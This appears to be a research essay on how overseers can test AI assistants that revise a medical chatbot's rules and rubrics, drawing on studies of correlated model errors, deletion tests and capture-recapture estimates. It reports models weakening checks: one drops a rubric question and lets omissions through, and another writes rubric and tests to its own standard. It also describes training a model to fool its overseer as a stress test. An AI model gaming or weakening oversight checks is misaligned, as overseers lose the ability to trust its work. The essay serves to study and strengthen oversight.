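The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's relative gain. Claude's gain was small, and Claude Code scored 59.7% without asking any questions. In these tests, another model played the user and could consult the detailed plan. One real person tried ten cases with GPT-5, and the results also improved as that person answered more questions.

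For the second-opinion rule, an assistant could ask overseers whether the chatbot should raise the subject unprompted, only when a user sounds unsure, or only on request. It could then ask which diagnoses count as serious. Overseers would answer these questions before reading a polished draft, which could make one answer look natural.

However, the simulated user already had the answers, while overseers may have no settled view. The AI also chooses the topics, so a neglected attribute may never come up. Zhou and colleagues warn that the method could amplify early misunderstandings, and they do not intend it for safety-critical uses.

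They also trained a model to ask better questions by penalizing it when users answered "don't care". This slightly improved the plans, but the penalty could discourage the AI from asking about neglected attributes, which overseers may not care about until someone explains the harm. A developer could instead treat "don't care" as a reason to show an example and ask again.

### A procedure for deciding

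These findings suggest the following order for the second-opinion rule:

1. Each overseer reads about ten original conversations without a summary. Working alone, they write down whether the rules should change, what a change should protect and how sure they are.
2. The assistant provides exact quotations, counts and relevant existing rules, including evidence against a change. It makes no recommendation. The overseers note anything that changes their minds.
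3. The overseers answer small questions about what the rule should cover and write down which test results would make them reject a draft.
4. The assistant shows its draft beside the current rule, with the test results. Each overseer votes before any discussion.
5. The overseers discuss the draft and decide. They record their reasons for rejecting it, or for approving it if they had first opposed a change.

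Setting the standard before seeing the results makes it harder to excuse a bad result. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies this idea to AI-assisted social science by having people make key decisions before the results are visible. It does not measure how reviewers behave, so the benefit for overseers still needs testing.

Collecting a judgment before and after the advice follows a standard experimental design, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses to measure reliance on AI. A company could calculate:

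switching rate = overseers who changed to the draft's position / overseers who first disagreed with it

A high rate of switching may just mean that the drafts are good. But if overseers switch as often for drafts that later fail as for drafts that work, the assistant is persuading them without helping them tell good drafts from bad ones.

Recorded reasons for rejection make it easier to notice when an assistant rewords a rejected idea. They can also reveal an attribute the assistant has neglected. If overseers reject three drafts because uninsured patients could not afford a second opinion, the assistant should include cost in future drafts. Requiring reasons only for rejections would make approval the easier choice, so overseers should write at least a sentence for approvals too.

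If the first three steps take each of five overseers an extra hour, they add five hours of staff time but can fit into one day. The hypothetical time budget already allowed five days for deciding. When a harm is urgent, the company can apply a temporary fix first, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic model. This reduces the harm while the overseers decide and eases the time pressure that seems to make people follow an AI's advice.

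## Checking what the assistant itself misses

Overseers who write down their views before they see an assistant's draft are better able to reject a bad one. They still can't vote on an attribute that neither they nor the assistant has thought of. A second assistant from another company could help, but only if it misses different things from the first.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of shared error has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

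error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 questions and both wrong on 1, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If both are instead wrong on 6, both are right on 86, so the observed agreement is 0.92. The error consistency is then 0.56, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means complete overlap.

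Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This trend is a problem because people rely more on AI checkers as models' errors become harder for people to find.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers, but so did accurate models that shared neither.

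The study closest to having two assistants check one rulebook is Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. It measures false agreement, which occurs when two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their errors, then:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

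The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 open models. They used a simple classifier called a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

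Some invented error rates show how this can happen:

| Pair | Error rates | Correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different families | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different families, second model slightly worse | 20% and 23% | 0.26 | 9.0% |
| Same family, both more accurate | 15% and 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

A developer choosing a second assistant should therefore look first at how accurate it is and only then at who made it.

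Adding more models has limited value too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that the judges' scores can't reveal an error shared by all the judges without an outside reference or further assumptions.

Contradictions can expose some of the errors two models share, even without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite in separate questions. If both models accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. But suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check catches those 6 errors but misses the other 4, because they look the same as correct answers.

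Using different models can still help find gaps that a single model misses. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used attempts at spreadsheet tasks to find gaps in 259 rubrics. Attempts from three model families led to repairs of 29 rubrics, and attempts from a single model led to repairs of 30, but only 9 rubrics were in both groups. AI reviewers examined 19 of the repairs that only the three families had prompted, and judged 11 to be improvements and 4 to be harmful. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three families had made.

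Most of these studies used questions with known answers, and none measured how often two assistants overlook the same human value. That overlap could be larger than the overlap the studies did measure, because no question prompts the assistants to consider a value they have neglected.

### The value of knowing what to check

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measured how much such a question helps. Nine models had to detect when a chatbot had revealed another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The models averaged 58.9%, against 50% for guessing. When Xu told them to check whether the value was of the right kind, they averaged 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score.

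This is encouraging for attributes that people have already named. Once the overseers add second opinions to the list, an assistant may check for them well. But nobody can give that hint for an unnamed attribute, so an assistant's results on a list of known harms probably overstate how well it finds new ones.

Models also generally struggle to detect what is missing. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did poorly at spotting deleted passages, especially when there were fewer deletions, but did much better when placeholders marked the gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that an evaluator of clinical notes can't use placeholders this way, because adding them would require already knowing where the omissions are. An assistant can instead list what a good answer should contain and check for each item, though the list will leave out anything the assistant overlooks.

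In the same work, the verification panel upheld 32.2% of the possible wrong doses it reviewed, but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. Some of the rejected omissions were presumably false alarms. Still, requiring a second model to confirm every flag under a strict standard of evidence could filter out the flags that matter most when an objective is incomplete.

### Deleting criteria and asking for them back

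The most direct test of an assistant is to remove part of an objective and see whether the assistant restores it. *Improving Requirements Completeness* (2023) applied this kind of test to BERT, an early language model. It withheld parts of software requirements and measured how much of the missing terminology BERT could predict and how much noise its predictions contained.

Suppose a medical chatbot has a rubric of 40 criteria. A developer deletes 10, then gives the assistant the remaining 30 and a sample of the chatbot's answers. The developer records how long each restoration takes and calculates:

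share restored = deleted criteria that the assistant proposes / all deleted criteria

false-flag rate = proposals that people reject / all proposals

If the assistant makes 24 proposals and 6 of them match 6 of the 10 deleted criteria, it has restored 60% of those criteria. The other 18 proposals are not necessarily wrong, since some may be attributes missing from the original rubric. If people accept 5 of them, the false-flag rate is 13 out of 24, or 54%. A program that counted every unmatched proposal as an error would report 75% and penalize the assistant for the 5 accepted proposals, which are its most useful work.

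In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version in which models wrote whole rubrics from a user's instruction. Five methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria that human experts had written, and between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched none of the experts'. Generating more rubrics for each instruction did not help.

One instruction was to work out the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, with no interest rate given. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that made up a rate of 3%.

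The gaps were worst for safety. Judges with AI-written rubrics chose the better of two answers in only 25% to 39% of safety cases, while judges with human rubrics did so in about 89% to 95%. Scores below 50% are possible because the benchmark is weighted toward pairs in which the worse answer looks better. A developer should report the share restored separately for each kind of criterion, since a good average could hide a failure on safety.

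The test also needs intact rubrics as a control. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, damaged expert-written rubrics in eight ways, including deleting criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right kind of damage, or correctly reported none, in 56.7% of cases, but it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. An assistant with that error rate would make overseers spend time on rubrics that need no repair.

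Deletion tests are limited because someone must already have thought of a criterion before it can be deleted. That criterion may also be common in the assistant's training data. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a truly neglected attribute. They built 12 imaginary cloud-computing systems and used rubrics to grade security reports about them. For each system, one report omitted a real weakness that lay outside the scenario the rubric's author had worked from.

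An AI revised one rubric after seeing 36 reports with human-style pass or fail labels, and added a broad question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. That rubric caught all 12 omissions. Asgari and colleagues then asked models to improve the rubric over four rounds without labels. Claude Opus 5.5 removed the broad question from nearly every rubric, calling it vague, and the rubrics then caught only three omissions in one run and one in another. Sonnet 5.5 replaced the question with a list of the weaknesses it expected, and its rubrics then also caught only three.

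The rubrics still caught every flaw that Asgari and colleagues had planted, so a test limited to known flaws would have shown no damage. Tests the AI wrote for itself also missed problems. In an earlier experiment, a model wrote 72 test reports and their intended verdicts, and a judge using the model's rubric agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts in every round. But the same rubric passed only 5.6% of the reports that were actually correct, because the model had written both the rubric and the tests to its own standard.

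Two rules prevented most of this damage. The first protects any criterion that came from people or from labeled examples against automatic changes. The second checks every other edit against labeled examples and blocks it if it would miss a problem that no other criterion catches or wrongly fail a good report. The broad question needed the first rule because each system had only one example of the omission that question caught. The experiment used only Claude models and synthetic reports, but protecting human-written criteria is easy enough to be worth doing anyway.

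### Judging without the objective

A second test compares scores under the revised objective with the judgments of people who haven't seen it. The objective may be missing something if they dislike an answer that scores well, and it may contain a false criterion if they approve of one that scores badly.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the first kind. Their judges mostly preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics and the untrained one when they didn't. Asgari and colleagues found the second kind in a public set of 160 answers that human annotators had checked for unsupported claims. A list of ten AI-written checks passed only 41% of the answers that the annotators considered faithful to their sources, while an AI judge without a list passed 81%. One check, which prohibited inferences beyond what a source directly supports, failed about half of the faithful answers to questions. Such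 answers often have to combine several passages, which the annotators had accepted.

A single accuracy figure can hide the second kind of disagreement. On a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed, the rubric that passed only 5.6% of correct reports would still be 89% accurate. The developer should separately report the share of good answers that pass and the share of bad answers that fail.

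Human judges should explain their choices, because a preference alone doesn't show which attribute is missing. A model is a poor substitute for them, because Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favor models that make mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, even though the Llama model was more accurate.

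This test can reveal an attribute that no criterion covers, but only if the judges can recognize the harm in what they read. Someone reading a single answer, for example, can't tell that the chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in another language.

### Rewarding a model for fooling the overseer

A revision process may look sound only because the model in training hasn't yet found its weak points. A tougher test pays the model to look for them. It needs a reference judge, someone more reliable than the overseer, such as a panel of doctors with plenty of time. One possible reward is:

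training reward = overseer's score + λ × (overseer's score − reference score)

The number λ sets how strong the incentive is. When the overseer and the reference judge agree, the reward is just the overseer's score, so an answer that both score at 8 earns 8. With λ at 0.5, an answer that the overseer scores at 7 and the doctors at 3 earns 9. The model therefore earns more by fooling the overseer than by giving good advice.

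The developer trains one model with the incentive and one without, and the assistant helps the overseer in both cases. If the overseer's scores stay close to the doctors' with the incentive, the process has withstood a deliberate attack. If a gap opens only with the incentive, the process has a weakness that ordinary training had not yet exploited. Repeating the test without the assistant shows how much protection the assistant adds. An assistant that points out problems can make up for an overseer who doesn't look for them, but not for one who sees them but gives them too little weight.

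The test depends on the reference judge noticing what the assistant misses. If the doctors also forget that some patients can't afford a second opinion, an answer that ignores cost earns no bonus and the test won't expose the omission. Passing also shows only that this model didn't find a weakness in this amount of training. A more capable model might find one. Since the test trains a model to deceive, the developer should keep that model isolated and never release it.

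### Flaws that experts have marked

Datasets of known flaws take less work to use because the developer doesn't have to train anything. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long solutions to problems, and experts have either confirmed that a solution is correct or marked its errors. The assistant sees a solution without the experts' notes and reports any errors it finds. The developer counts how many real errors the assistant catches and how often it objects to a correct solution.

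On some of the tasks, experts did better than the best models Recchia and colleagues tested. Those tasks are particularly useful for studying oversight because people can still tell when the assistant is wrong, though newer models may have caught up on some of them.

These datasets test whether an assistant can find a mistake in reasoning, which is different from noticing that an objective neglects a value. An explanation of a surgical procedure can be correct at every step and still ignore what the patient wants. A developer could build a closer test by collecting answers from its own history that turned out to be harmful, especially those whose harm took a long time to discover. Keeping the collection private would prevent the assistant from learning it in training.

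### Estimating how much nobody has found

None of these tests shows how many omissions remain in a real objective. Capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in the next catch are marked.

Software engineers do the same with defects. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the practice to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as one catch. Briand and colleagues later tested it on documents in which they had planted 15 to 29 known defects, to compare the estimates with the true counts.

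Suppose one assistant finds 20 omissions in a rulebook and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first assistant found 10 of the second one's 15, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all omissions, its 20 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the assistants have found 25 different omissions, which leaves about 5 unfound. (A common correction for small samples gives 29.5 instead of 30.)

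Now suppose the rulebook has another 20 omissions that neither assistant can recognize. The true total is then 50, and 25 remain unfound. But the assistants still find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30, and running them again would not change it.

The estimate is also too low, though by less, when the assistants can find the difficult omissions but rarely do. If each assistant finds a different two of the 20 difficult omissions, the estimate rises to 22 × 17 / 10, or about 37, still far below 50. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow some bugs to be harder to find than others. These versions can reduce the error, but no version can count omissions that the assistants have no chance of finding.

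False flags raise the estimate, because two assistants seldom invent the same one. The repairs in *RubricCraft* would give an estimate of 29 × 30 / 9, or about 97 faulty rubrics out of 259, but some of those repairs made things worse. People should therefore confirm each omission before counting it. Two lists are also fewer than the four inspectors that *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

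A list from outside is more useful than a third assistant. Suppose a patients' group names 12 omissions, and only 6 of them are among the assistants' 25. The assistants seem to have found half of all the omissions, so the new estimate is 25 × 12 / 6 = 50. This is exactly right only if the group is equally likely to name any omission, and real patients will notice some kinds more than others. Even so, the overseers would know from the 6 omissions that neither assistant had found that the earlier estimate of 30 was far too low.

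### When to slow down or look elsewhere

The tests take time, so overseers can't run all of them for every revision. Some signs justify the extra delay:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Users keep complaining about something the assistant never flags | Read the complaints in full and talk to some of the people who made them |
| Scores rise, but people who haven't seen the criteria prefer the old version | Stop training and go back to the saved copy |
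| The assistant restores few of the deleted safety criteria | Have domain experts write those criteria |
| A revision removes or narrows a criterion that people added | Hold the revision until the overseers have voted on it |
| An outside list has little in common with the assistants' findings | Collect more outside lists before revising again |
| New revisions arrive before the tests of the last one are finished | Make fewer revisions and slow the system's training or rollout |

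The last response has two parts because if overseers slow only the revisions, the system keeps changing while they deliberate, and the harm grows.

An assistant that reports nothing new is harder to interpret, because the objective may be in good shape or the assistant may have reached the limit of what it can recognize. A fresh deletion test helps distinguish the two. If the assistant fails to restore criteria that people have just removed, its lack of new flags is very weak evidence that the objective is in good shape. If it restores nearly all of them, the overseers still need outside review, but they can reasonably seek it every few months instead of before each revision.

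Whom to ask depends on the kind of harm. Doctors can judge which diagnoses need a second opinion, and uninsured patients know what getting one costs them. Incident reports are most useful for harms that appear long after the conversation. If the chatbot talks a user out of a second opinion, the user may give it a high rating and learn a year later that the diagnosis was wrong. The evidence is then in a hospital's records, which an assistant that reads only the chatbot's conversations can't see.
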